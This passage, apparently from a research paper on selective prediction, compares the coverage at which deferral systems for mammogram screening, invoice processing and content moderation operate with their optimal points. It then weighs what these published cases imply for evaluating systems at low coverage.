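The judge in this test also counted as errors actions such as revisiting the same room, which may only waste a step, so the error rate is less alarming than it would be for mammograms. With perplexity as the uncertainty score and GPT-5.2 as the larger model, the system completed 80.8% of the household tasks, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone.

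### Operating coverage compared with the optimal point

The next table uses overall accuracy as the optimal point for systems that can accept any class. For systems that can only clear exams as normal, it uses the share of exams without cancer, which is about 99% in a screening population.

| System | Kind of evidence | Optimal point | Operating coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basware invoices | Offline test on company data | 54% to 71% (inferred) | 73.2% |
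| PRAIM, normal tags | Live use, with radiologists reading every exam | 99.4% | 56.7% |
| Córdoba trial, low-risk exams | Prospective trial, with standard double reading alongside | about 99% | about two-thirds |
| Leibig and colleagues | Retrospective simulation | about 91% | about 65%, including suspicious exams |
| Dembrower and colleagues | Retrospective simulation | about 99% | over 60% |
| *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms* | Retrospective simulation | about 99% | 19.3% |
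| Kivlichan and colleagues | Benchmark simulation | 92% to 98% | 80% to 99.9% |
| Piatrashyn and colleagues | Benchmark simulation | 64.5% | about 85% |

Basware and ReDAct reject fewer cases than they would at their optimal points. Their base models are often wrong, so checking as many cases as there are errors would be expensive. All five breast screening systems refer far more exams than they would at their optimal points. Cancer is so rare that referring only as many exams as there are cancers, or as many as the software misclassifies, would leave radiologists with very little to read and miss too many cancers.

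The software that Leibig and colleagues tested is the clearest case, because it decides both classes and has a published accuracy. It refers about 35% of exams, but a score limited to coverages above the optimal point would evaluate it only at rejection rates up to 9%. That range includes full coverage, where the software does worse than the average radiologist.

### How far these cases support the claim

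Seven of the eight systems accept more than half of their cases at the settings in the table, which supports the view that low coverages matter less in practice. A limit near 50% rejection would include most of these settings, but not the triage model with a coverage of 19.3% or the strictest configuration from Leibig and colleagues. The figures give little support to a cut at the optimal point, which would exclude all the screening systems and some of the moderation settings.

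However, none of the eight sources reports how many cases a live system decided with nobody checking. In the two closest to practice, PRAIM and the Córdoba trial, radiologists read every case. A hospital that removed the radiologists might well choose a stricter threshold than a study in which radiologists catch the software's mistakes.

Published cases are also not a random sample of deployments. Five of the eight concern the same disease, and vendors have an interest in several of the results. Vara funded the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, and some of its employees co-authored both that paper and the PRAIM study. A company that can automate only a tenth of its cases has less reason to publish that figure and may not deploy the system.

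Low coverage can still be worthwhile when there are many cases. Clearing a tenth of the exams in PRAIM would have spared radiologists more than 46,000 exams, each of which normally needs two readings. A programme that began cautiously at that level would depend entirely on the low-coverage region of the curve.
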